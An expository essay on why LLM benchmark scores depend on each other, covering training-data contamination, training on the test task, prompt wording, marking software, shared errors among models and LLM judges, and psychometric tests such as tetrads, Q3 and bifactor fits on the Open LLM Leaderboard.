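SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software tasks from 12 public code repositories. OpenAI, which created it, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision partly to contamination. For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns to test what they had memorized. Each of the three could, for some tasks, reproduce the original programmer's fix or details of the task's text word for word. GPT-5 was given the fix, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

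The other reason was faulty marking. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests look for a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. A good programmer would probably fail this task, but a model that remembers the original fix could pass.

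Flawed tasks therefore make contamination matter more. The audit's figures imply that about 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, and on these, differences between strong models may depend more on memory than on skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the task did not mention, along with the correct software version in which it was introduced.

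The three models came from three developers, and the contamination likely came from public code that many developers use for training. This would link SWE-bench Verified to any other benchmark built from the same repositories. But finding contamination in every model tested doesn't establish dependence between benchmarks, because a boost that was equal for all models wouldn't vary between them. We would also need to know whether some models memorized more than others of the same capability, and whether the same models memorized more of other benchmarks.

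OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder cases of contamination there, with no model reproducing a complete fix. But OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

A controlled experiment shows that one decision about training data can change several benchmark scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The clean version averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks, and the contaminated version averaged 53.3%. The gain was 18.3 points on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, 10.5 on Minerva Math and zero on the 2023 AMC competition.

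If half the models in an equally capable group had this contamination, the covariance between two scores would be a quarter of the product of their gains. That gives 18.3 × 10.5 / 4 = 48 squared points for AIME 2025 and Minerva Math, but zero for either of them paired with the AMC. A benchmark's leak into training data therefore doesn't add to the dependence if it doesn't raise the benchmark's score.

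Developers may not notice when training data overlaps with a benchmark. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the overlap lowers training loss and raises accuracy, just as real improvement would. To tell the two apart, developers need something outside the usual training measurements, such as a private version of the benchmark.

### Contamination without copies

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for matching text, which misses training examples that pose the same problem in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls these examples semantic duplicates. The researchers searched 1% of the pretraining text and all the later training sets of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs,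 and for 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming contest site Codeforces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves, so the model had learned something that applied to puzzles it hadn't seen. Accuracy on True Detective, a related benchmark, stayed at about 28%. This is only weak evidence that the gain was confined to MuSR, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on True Detective and a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown up.

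In a second experiment, they used a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and added duplicates of half the MuSR items to three models' training data at that rate per item. The models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than after clean training. However, the duplicates together still made up 5% of the training examples, and a full-sized training run might dilute them much more.

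Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on MBPP by about 8 points and also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another test of short Python programs, from 55.3% to 67.0%. If half of a group of equally capable models received this training, their scores on the two benchmarks would have a covariance of about 8 × 11.7 / 4 = 23 squared points. This is nearly as much as capability produces when expected scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The HumanEval gain is just over two standard errors, so its size is uncertain. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems had no such effect on HumanEval.

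But it's debatable whether these models were still "equally capable" after the extra training. They had practised writing short Python programs and then did better on a different test of the same skill, which many people would call learning.

### Skill or nuisance

Developers also choose training data with benchmarks in mind, without including any test items. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of web documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions, trains a classifier on those scores, and uses it to filter the whole pool of documents. A developer could use examples from ten benchmarks at once, which might raise all ten scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such practices "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and stress that this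 is not misconduct.

Suppose half the models on a leaderboard have trained on thousands of worked exam problems and therefore score 10 points higher on every benchmark. This difference contributes 25 squared points to each score's variance, other differences in capability contribute 100, and independent errors contribute 50. The training may have improved the models' reasoning or only how they set out an answer.

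| | Training taught reasoning | Training taught the format |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the trait | 125 | 100 |
| Variance from a shared nuisance factor | 0 | 25 |
| Variance from independent errors | 50 | 50 |
| Variance of each score | 175 | 175 |
| Covariance of any two scores | 125 | 125 |
| Best linear guess of the trait for one score 20 points above average | +14.3 | +11.4 |

More data of the same kind would not help us choose between the two explanations, because each score is the same sum in both cases and only the label on one term differs. The same is true of an error component that all benchmarks share.

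If the training raised some scores more than others, an analyst might be able to separate its effect from other influences on the scores, for example with Hu's method for several traits. This would produce two factors and their loadings, but the loadings wouldn't show which factor should be called "capability", or whether both should.

One argument for counting the effect of such training as capability is that all of a model's skills come from training, just as we count what a lawyer learned in law school as part of their competence. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own work, that developers may not need models that cope with unfamiliar tasks if they can train them on all the common ones. A buyer who plans to use a model as released would also want the score to reflect all the training it has had.

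People use benchmarks to predict performance on other tasks, so if training improves a model only on questions written in a benchmark's style, its score will overstate its performance on other tasks. Comparisons can also be unfair if one developer has prepared its models for the test format and another hasn't. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models scored higher on the knowledge test MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. When they adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models followed the same trend.

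Their approach, now called train-before-test, gives every model the same task-relevant training before the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a version that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question, then on the benchmark's other questions. In this second step it is rewarded for giving its own most frequent answer, so the step doesn't use the correct answers.

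Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further on mathematics. In the originally reported scores, these fine-tuned models averaged 27 points above the base model. After all the models had received the same practice, the gap almost vanished. One exception, a model trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead.

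This suggests that most of the 27 points came from familiarity with the task, but the base model may instead have become better at mathematics during the practice. When Wang and Heckel had models practise on one half of a benchmark and tested them on the other, the models did about equally well on both halves, so they hadn't just memorised particular questions. But both halves contain the same kind of mathematics problem, so this check can't separate skill from familiarity with the format. The reward is more informative, because a model rewarded for agreeing with itself can't learn a method it never uses, although it can become more consistent. Whether consistency is part of mathematical ability again depends on the definition.

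I'd draw the line by transfer

 to the tasks that matter for the decision at hand. The effect of training is part of the trait to the extent that it improves performance on those tasks, and a nuisance to the extent that it improves only the benchmark scores. For someone who needs short Python programs, the gain from MBPP to HumanEval counts as skill. Someone who needs a large codebase maintained can't assume so without testing it. A safety evaluator may need a different standard, because users can fine-tune a freely available model. If a little practice would unlock a dangerous ability, the score before practice understates the risk.

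Training on test tasks is a common cause of benchmark scores when it helps with something that many benchmarks share, such as multiple-choice questions. If each model was trained for a different set of benchmarks, the effects on any two scores may be independent, in which case the training adds noise and lowers their correlation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) observe that benchmarks of similar skills often rank models differently, and they connect this with differences in preparation.

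### Prompts, marking and settings

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, write a model's result on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's true performance on the question, s is the effect of the wording xᵢ, r is the effect of settings h such as the amount of randomness in the answers, g is the effect of context c such as general instructions to the model, and εᵢ is random error. Since r and g don't depend on the question, they can affect every item in a benchmark and every benchmark that an evaluator runs with the same settings and context.

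The wording effect can also persist across items. If one person writes all the questions in a similar style, and that style raises a model's score by 5 points, the results look the same as those of a model that is 5 points better and unaffected by style. Jo and Wilson prove that true performance isn't identifiable in this case, because we can add any constant to θᵢ and subtract it from s without changing the results.

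One study tested seven small open models on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and LMEntry, a set of simple language tasks, and compared scores on the original questions with average scores over many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave a systematically higher or lower score, by up to 15 points. The direction varied between models. On a task about rhyming words, for example, the original wording lowered a Llama model's score and raised a Qwen model's. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, was also sensitive to wording.

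The effect of prompt wording differs between models, as it must to be a common cause of benchmark scores. It links scores on two benchmarks only if models that do badly with the wording of one tend to do badly with the wording of the other. That seems likely when an evaluator puts all questions into one template, and less likely when the benchmarks have separate authors and templates.

Marking software can have the same effect. Many evaluations use a program to find the final answer in a model's response, and the program may miss answers in an unexpected format. Suppose it misses 10% of the right answers from half the models in a group of equal capability. If the affected models should score 70% on one benchmark and 50% on another, they score 63% and 45% instead. Across the group, the lost points give the two scores a covariance of 7 × 5 / 4 = 8.75 squared points. Using different programs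 for the two benchmarks would remove this covariance, unless both programs failed on the same models. But when developers report their own scores, each may use the same software for every benchmark, which makes the developer a common cause.

Scaffolds and test dates can also be linked. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold for that benchmark in February 2026. If an evaluator upgraded the scaffolds for several benchmarks at once without retesting older models, models tested later would have an advantage on all those benchmarks. Retesting every model would remove this advantage, but not the dependence that arises if the new scaffolds suit some models better than others.

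Whether reasoning effort is a nuisance factor depends on whether the population consists of models or of models at particular effort settings. Each row in Zhu's table is a model at one effort setting, so a higher setting can be part of what makes that configuration capable. If each row were meant to represent a model, and some evaluators chose high effort while others chose low, the setting would move all of a model's scores together without any difference in the model. Changing the definition of the trait in this way would not change the scores.

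### Model families

Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned (further trained) or merged versions of a few base models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses data from this leaderboard on 285 models from only 170 families.

This reduces the information in the table. If 60% of the variance in capability lay between families, then by the formula used earlier for questions about the same passage, a family of 332 models would be worth only 1.7 independent ones for estimating the population's average capability. This does not affect identification, but the estimates would be much less precise than if every row were an independent model.

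A base model can also make scores dependent. If it learned a lot of chemistry, its descendants probably inherit the advantage on science benchmarks described earlier. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model as a common cause in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They analysed six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had scores for 4,576 models, and worked out the base model for 3,360 of them.

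Across the whole leaderboard, one component accounted for 76% of the variance in scores, a second for 15% and a third for 6%. Jin and colleagues then repeated the analysis for the descendants of each of the eight most common base models. For five base models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, the three main components spanned nearly the same space. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B resembled each other but differed from those five, and Qwen2.5-0.5B differed from all the others. Jin and colleagues also hid some scores of models based on Qwen2.5-14B and predicted them more accurately from that family alone than from the entire leaderboard.

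One possible explanation is that loadings differ between families. If so, knowing θ isn't enough to make two scores independent. When the loadings λ₁ and λ₂ vary between families, and family is unrelated to θ, the scores of models with the same θ have the covariance

Cov(λ₁θ, λ₂θ | θ) = θ² Cov(λ₁, λ₂)

Suppose the loadings on two benchmarks are 12 and 14 in half the families and 8 and 10 in the rest, so their covariance across families is 4. The scores are independent among models of average capability, where θ = 0, but have a covariance of 16 squared points among models two standard deviations above average. The dependence would be strongest among the most and least capable models.

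Jin and colleagues then looked for causal relations between capabilities. Their statistical model assumes that a few capabilities determine all the scores in the same linear way for every base model, while the strength of the effects between capabilities can vary. For over 1,500 models from four base models, they found three factors in a chain. The first matches BIG-Bench Hard and seems to represent general reasoning. It affects the second, which matches the instruction-following test IFEval. The second affects the third, which matches the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

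They checked the second link by fine-tuning four base models on instruction-following data from IFEval:

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

Training on instructions improved mathematics scores for the two Qwen models only. Jin and colleagues suggest that some gains on MATH come from following the required format better rather than from better mathematical reasoning. If so, instruction following would be a nuisance factor when measuring mathematical ability. It would link MATH to IFEval, and its strength would depend on the base model.

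The chain itself is less certain. When Jin and colleagues added two more base models, the first factor changed into a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions, although the other two factors stayed the same. The third factor is almost identical to the MATH score (R² = 1.00). If some models had seen MATH problems in training, the factor would include the effect on their scores, because no other benchmark contributes enough to average it out.

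Comparing models only within a family removes the effect of whatever they all inherited, but much of that is capability. The remaining variation is smaller and comes mostly from fine-tuning. A within-family analysis therefore measures a narrower trait, and the remaining nuisance factors, such as the format of the fine-tuning data, may be larger relative to that trait.

### Errors that different models share

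Models also make many of the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if models picked wrong answers at random. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33%. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture, after adjusting for other characteristics. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

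Even without a common cause, models would probably agree more often than if they picked wrong answers at random, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mislabelled questions may also explain part of the pattern among accurate models. If 4% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers those questions correctly will lose 4 points. That is 10% of the points lost by a model that scores 60%, but 40% of those lost by a model that scores 90%. Two accurate models could therefore agree on many answers that are correct but marked wrong.

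Some relationships between models aren't public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between the two models. An analyst who groups models by developer would put these two in different families.

Shared mistakes are a similarity between models, the rows of the table, whereas conditional independence concerns benchmarks, the columns. Two models may both miss a question because it is hard, and this doesn't link one benchmark to another. But shared mistakes can link benchmarks when a language model marks the answers. A judge that makes the same mistake as a model will mark the model's wrong answer correct. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the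 same company or with the same architecture. If one judge marks two benchmarks, models that share its mistakes get inflated scores on both.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs of models that judged the same true and false claims. It covered 15 open models from five families and used simple classifiers to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors had a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. But both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't, and this difference was reversed with another type of classifier. The models judged fixed claims, however, and a judge may share more errors with a model when marking that model's writing.

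Even a small advantage adds covariance. Suppose a judge gives its own family 3 extra points on each of two benchmarks, and a fifth of the models at a given level of capability belong to that family. The added covariance is 3 × 3 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.4 squared points, or 6% of the covariance that capability produces among models whose expected scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. A panel of judges would reduce favouritism towards one family, but not mistakes that all the judges share. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two.

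## Tests for leftover dependence and what they find on leaderboards

Public item lists show which questions two benchmarks share, but developers rarely publish their training data, and many leaderboards don't record every prompt and setting. Analysts therefore have to look for signs of other shared influences in the scores. Three benchmark scores are too few, because the three-covariance formula can fit them perfectly even when errors are dependent. With four scores, or with results on individual items, an analyst can fit a single trait and check for associations it doesn't explain.

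### Tetrad equations

If four benchmarks have independent errors, the covariance of any two is the product of their loadings. Suppose we multiply the covariance of one pair by the covariance of the other pair. The result is λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄ however we divide the benchmarks into pairs, so

c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃

Spearman used these tetrad equations in his research on intelligence. Four scores have ten variances and covariances, but there are only eight unknowns, which leaves two conditions, the tetrad equations.

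In the earlier example, every benchmark had a loading of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, and overlap between benchmarks 1 and 2 added 0.3 to their covariance. If we add a fourth benchmark with no overlap, the three products are 1.3, 1 and 1, so the first equation fails. We would get the same products if benchmarks 3 and 4 overlapped instead, so the failure doesn't show which pair overlaps. A fifth benchmark with no overlap would distinguish the two cases, because the equations hold for benchmarks 1, 3, 4 and 5 only if 3 and 4 don't overlap.

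Zhu's table has complete rows for 96 models. With that many models, the difference between two products has a standard error of about 0.1 if the scores are normally distributed. We would probably notice a difference of 0.3 but usually miss the difference of 0.1 that a 20% overlap causes.

The tests can also give false alarms, because their equations assume that scores are linear in the trait. Suppose two easy and two hard benchmarks follow the curves from the earlier table of bounded scores, and all their errors are independent. The covariance of the easy pair times that of the hard pair is then nearly twice either of the other products. An analyst could mistake this for evidence of two separate abilities.

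The equations still hold under some kinds of overlap. Suppose a developer compiles benchmark 1 by taking 30% of its items from each of three other benchmarks of the same length. Each overlap adds 0.15 to benchmark 1's covariance with that benchmark. Every product contains exactly one covariance that involves benchmark 1, so all three products equal 1.15 and the test does not detect the overlap. The trait would appear to explain 88% of the variance in benchmark 1, when the true share is 67%.

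### Conditional association

A second test uses Holland and Rosenbaum's condition that two scores never covary negatively among models selected by their other results. The condition holds for rising curves of any shape, so floors and ceilings don't cause false alarms.

The test can reveal a trade-off between skills, as in the table of 100 invented models, but it is almost useless for detecting shared items, because they push covariances up. If the scores in the example are normal, benchmarks 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.63 among models with the same score on benchmark 3, compared with 0.33 if they didn't overlap. The overlap does lower the covariance of benchmarks 1 and 3 among models with the same score on benchmark 2, from 0.33 to 0.13. But even if benchmarks 1 and 2 were exact copies with the same answers, this covariance would only fall to zero, which the condition allows.

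### Yen's Q3

In 1984, the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed Q3, a test for leftover dependence between individual items. The analyst fits a latent trait, uses it to predict each model's chance of getting each item right, and subtracts the prediction from the actual result. Q3 is the correlation across models between two items' residuals. Near-copies and questions about the same passage should have a high Q3, because a model that does better than predicted on one will tend to do so on the other.

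Anything that the fitted trait has absorbed disappears from the residuals. This makes the average Q3 over all pairs a poor summary. In the simplest item response model, the best-fitting ability makes the expected number of right answers equal to the actual number, so each model's residuals add up to zero. If J items have residuals with variance s² and an average correlation of Q̄, the variance of the sum is

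Js² + J(J − 1)s²Q̄ = 0

and therefore Q̄ = −1/(J − 1). For 100 items, the average is −0.01 however strongly the items depend on each other.

Suppose those 100 items are really 50 items that each appear twice, and every model gives the same answer both times. Each pair of copies then has a Q3 of 1. But these make up only 1% of the 4,950 pairs, and the remaining pairs average −0.02, so the average over all pairs is still −0.01.

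### Modification indices

A modification index measures how much better a statistical model would fit if it allowed one particular error covariance. The analyst first fits the trait with all error covariances fixed at zero. Let U be the slope of the log-likelihood as one of those covariances, ψ, moves away from zero, and let I be the information about ψ that remains after allowing for the other unknowns. The index is

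U² / I

If ψ is zero, the index exceeds 3.84 5% of the time in large samples. The ratio U/I estimates the size and sign of the missing covariance, and analysts usually convert it to a correlation.

In a large table, the size of a leftover correlation matters more than its significance. With 3,000 models, a leftover correlation of 0.04 is enough to exceed 3.84. A high index also doesn't identify the cause, or even the right pair. If we fit one trait by least squares to the four benchmarks in the tetrad example, the leftover covariance is 0.08 for the overlapping pair and 0.11 for the clean pair. Allowing an error covariance for either pair makes the fit perfect, but if we choose the clean pair, we get the same wrong trait variances as before, 1.3 for the overlapping benchmarks and 0.77 for the clean ones.

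### A component in every score passes all four tests

Suppose a nuisance factor w affects every benchmark in proportion to its loading, so that score j is

Xⱼ = λⱼθ + kλⱼw + eⱼ = λⱼ(θ + kw) + eⱼ

where k is the strength of the nuisance factor and the errors eⱼ are independent. These scores fit a one-trait statistical model perfectly, with θ + kw as the trait. If every loading is 1 and w adds 0.3 to every covariance, the three tetrad products are all 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69. Every score rises with θ + kw, so conditional association holds. The fitted trait is θ + kw, which leaves independent residuals for Q3 and no error covariance for a modification index to find. The same argument applies to individual items.

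Hardy and colleagues prove that, given enough models, a modification index will generally detect an omitted factor that affects two items. Effects proportional to the loadings are an exception, and effects that are only roughly proportional are hard to detect in practice. Suppose an omitted factor w has variance 1 and raises four scores by 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 points per unit, and the scores have loadings of 1 and independent errors of variance 0.2. The tetrad products are then 1.69, 1.69 and 1.70, and detecting that difference at two standard errors would take more than 10,000 models.

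Practice with exam questions could have such an effect if it raised scores on all benchmarks. An evaluator who routinely tests some models at higher reasoning effort could also produce it. A table of scores can therefore pass every test for leftover dependence and still give a biased estimate of capability.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues applied these ideas to the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 4,287 models submitted by 13 March 2025 and their answers to about 20,000 items from six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR, IFEval and the hardest level of MATH.

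They compared six possible structures for the traits behind the answers. Fitting all the items at once would have taken too much computation, so they fitted all six structures to a small random sample of items drawn from every benchmark. They did this 400 times so that no conclusion would depend on a few unusual items. They also refitted the structures after shuffling the benchmark labels, so that an item from MATH might count as an IFEval item. If a structure fits well because benchmarks measure distinct things, shuffling should worsen the fit.

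The table shows the comparative fit index, which measures how much better a structure fits than one with no associations between items. A perfect fit scores 1, and researchers usually look for at least 0.95.

| Structure | Fit with true labels | Fit with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| A separate trait for each benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| One general trait | 0.76 | no labels used |
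| Benchmark traits that all depend on a general trait | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Benchmark traits that correlate freely | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bifactor: a general trait plus an uncorrelated trait for each benchmark | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark traits | 0.89 | 0.87 |

No structure reached 0.95, but all except the first met the usual standard for a close fit on another common measure, the root mean square error of approximation. The two measures assess different things, and Hardy and colleagues consider both conventional cut-offs unreliable for data of this size.

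The first row rules out unrelated abilities. The second shows that a single trait explains much of the association, but adding benchmark traits improves the fit. Hardy and colleagues chose the ordinary bifactor structure for their later analyses. The version with correlated benchmark traits fitted the associations better but predicted held-out answers less well. It assigned a higher probability to a random right answer than to a random wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary bifactor structure.

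The results with shuffled labels make the benchmark traits look less meaningful. The ordinary bifactor structure improved on a single trait by 0.083 with true labels and by 0.037 with random ones, so a little under half of its advantage didn't depend on which benchmark an item came from. The version with correlated traits kept almost 90% of its advantage with random labels. Part of the advantage that remains comes from having more unknowns to adjust. Hardy and colleagues also see it as a sign that some dependence links items from different benchmarks, for example because those items reward the same answer format.

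Modification indices also showed that, even under the best structures, some pairs of items kept an association that the traits didn't explain. This recurred across different samples of items. All six structures tended to underestimate the links between items from different benchmarks.

MuSR and IFEval were an exception, because the structures predicted a stronger association between their items than the data showed. Training could explain this. In a separate analysis, models with a chat template, usually a sign of training to follow instructions, scored 1.82 units higher on IFEval's own trait and 1.03 units lower on MuSR's. The MuSR estimate varied much more with the choice of items, so the drop on MuSR is less certain than the gain on IFEval.

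These findings come from one leaderboard of freely available models, many of them related, and from benchmarks that are now largely too easy for the best models. The general trait also needs careful interpretation, because Hardy and colleagues note that bifactor models of human data tend to overstate its strength by absorbing dependence between items. They leave open whether the same happens with language models.

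### Who submitted the model, and who stays at the top

Hardy and colleagues also divided the variance of the benchmark scores by source. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, the contributor for 8.6%, the architecture for 4.2%, and the type of deployment, such as a chat model or a merged model, for 1.9%. "Contributor" means the account that submitted a model, together with whether the model and its base model were still available. The remaining variance came from interactions between these sources and from unexplained variation.

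The contributor share of about 9% understates how much contributors matter for rankings, because a benchmark's difficulty is the same for every model. Without the 43% from difficulty, contributors account for 15% of the rest. The contributor share was larger than the architecture share however finely Hardy and colleagues divided the categories. It fell to 3.0% after they controlled for size and deployment and used latent traits instead of raw scores.

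The 8.6% is the part of a contributor's effect that raises or lowers all six benchmark scores by the same amount, which is close to the kind of component the four tests can't detect. An account may submit better models because its owners have better training methods, which most people would count as capability, or because they prepare models for the leaderboard. Another 3.7% comes from contributors whose models do better on some benchmarks than on others, and only this part is likely to affect the test results much.

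Finally, Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general trait, using the version of their analysis that accounts for size, deployment and contributor. The new ranking correlated with the leaderboard's at 0.86. About 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% stayed there. Of the bottom 1%, 64% stayed in place.

Some reshuffling at the top is inevitable, since small changes can reorder models with similar scores. But if the two rankings followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.86, about half of the top 1% would stay there. Losing all but one suggests that the highest positions depended unusually heavily on what the adjustment removed, which Hardy and colleagues call ecosystem noise. Some of it may have been skill, though, because adjusting for contributors also takes credit away from those who train models well.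 The result shows that the top places are sensitive to the scoring method, but not that the adjusted order is right.

### A more reassuring result

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about local independence. They developed ATLAS, which estimates a model's ability from a few dozen well-chosen items instead of a whole benchmark. To choose the items, they fitted an item response model to answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 3,467 to 4,680 models for each of five older benchmarks. They then calculated Q3 for pairs of items. The last column uses an adjusted Q3, which accounts for the average Q3.

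| Benchmark | Items | Mean Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well for each benchmark. They attribute the exceptions to a few pairs of items with similar templates or topics.

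This is consistent with Hardy and colleagues' findings, because the two studies looked for dependence in different places. Li and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately, so each had its own trait. If a model's skill at multiple-choice questions raises its results on every item in ARC, that skill becomes part of ARC's trait and leaves no residual. Separate fits also can't reveal dependence between ARC and HellaSwag, the kind that matters when we combine their scores. Hardy and colleagues found their most consistent problems in the links between benchmarks.

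Filtering also made the remaining items more uniform. Li and colleagues removed items that over 95% of models got right and items whose results had a correlation below 0.1 with the total score. This is sensible when building an efficient test, since such items provide little information about the trait. But an item that measures something else will often correlate weakly with the total score, so the filter removes some of the evidence for a second dimension before anyone tests for dependence.

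The thresholds differ too. Li and colleagues counted pairs above 0.20, while a modification index in a sample of 3,000 models can flag a correlation of 0.04. The same data could therefore show many violations in one study and none in the other.

Even within each benchmark, a mean near zero is little evidence that the items are independent. The fitted ability absorbs most of what the items share, so we would expect a mean near zero either way. The statistical model behind ATLAS gives items different weights, so residuals don't have to add up to exactly zero, but the mean still tends to be close to zero.

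The 1% of pairs above 0.20 can't be due to chance. With the 3,747 models used for ARC, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.016, so 0.20 is twelve standard errors from zero. Even 1% of pairs can involve most of the items, as in the test where every item appeared twice. If ARC's rate applies to all pairs in its bank of 839 items, an average item has about nine partners with a correlation above 0.20. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives 56. Li and colleagues fitted the items in subsets of roughly a hundred, where an average item would still have about one such partner.

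Even a small average correlation can matter when there are many items. By the formula used earlier for questions about the same passage, a mean correlation of 0.011 across all 839 ARC items would multiply the error variance of the average score by 1 + 838 × 0.011, or about 10. The score's standard deviation around its predicted value would then be about three times what it would be under independence. These figures are rough because they treat all residuals as equally variable.

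Li and colleagues also ranked models on two related benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.74 when based on estimated ability and 0.50 when based on raw accuracy. This is good evidence that their method removes some noise specific to one benchmark. But the comparison can't distinguish mathematical ability from a nuisance factor that affects both tests, since either would make the rankings agree.

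### How many dimensions the scores have

If one trait doesn't explain all the dependence between scores, the obvious next step is to add another. Studies disagree about how many traits are needed, partly because they analyse different benchmarks.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Only the factor mentioned earlier passed. It explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks, and every benchmark loads above 0.76 on it.

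This is strong evidence for a large common factor but weak evidence that it is the only one. A skill that only one of the ten benchmarks measures can't form a factor, because no other score varies with it, so the analysis counts it as error in that benchmark. The same study's image version of Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, may be an example. Its scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns. The second figure comes from six models, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99. Still, a set of benchmarks with more visual puzzles might well have produced a second factor.

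Epoch AI found a second component in its own collection of benchmark scores and called it "Claudiness", because Claude models scored highest on it. Models high in Claudiness do better than their general capability would predict on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, and worse on mathematics and images. This matches the residuals of the Epoch Capabilities Index described earlier. Another version of the index has four axes instead of one. Extra axes always fit the existing scores at least as well, so a better test is whether they improve predictions of scores left out of the fit. In Zhu's data, linear methods predicted hidden benchmarks somewhat better with three factors than with one.

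Safety benchmarks are much less uniform. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They interpret the three factors as follows:

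| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

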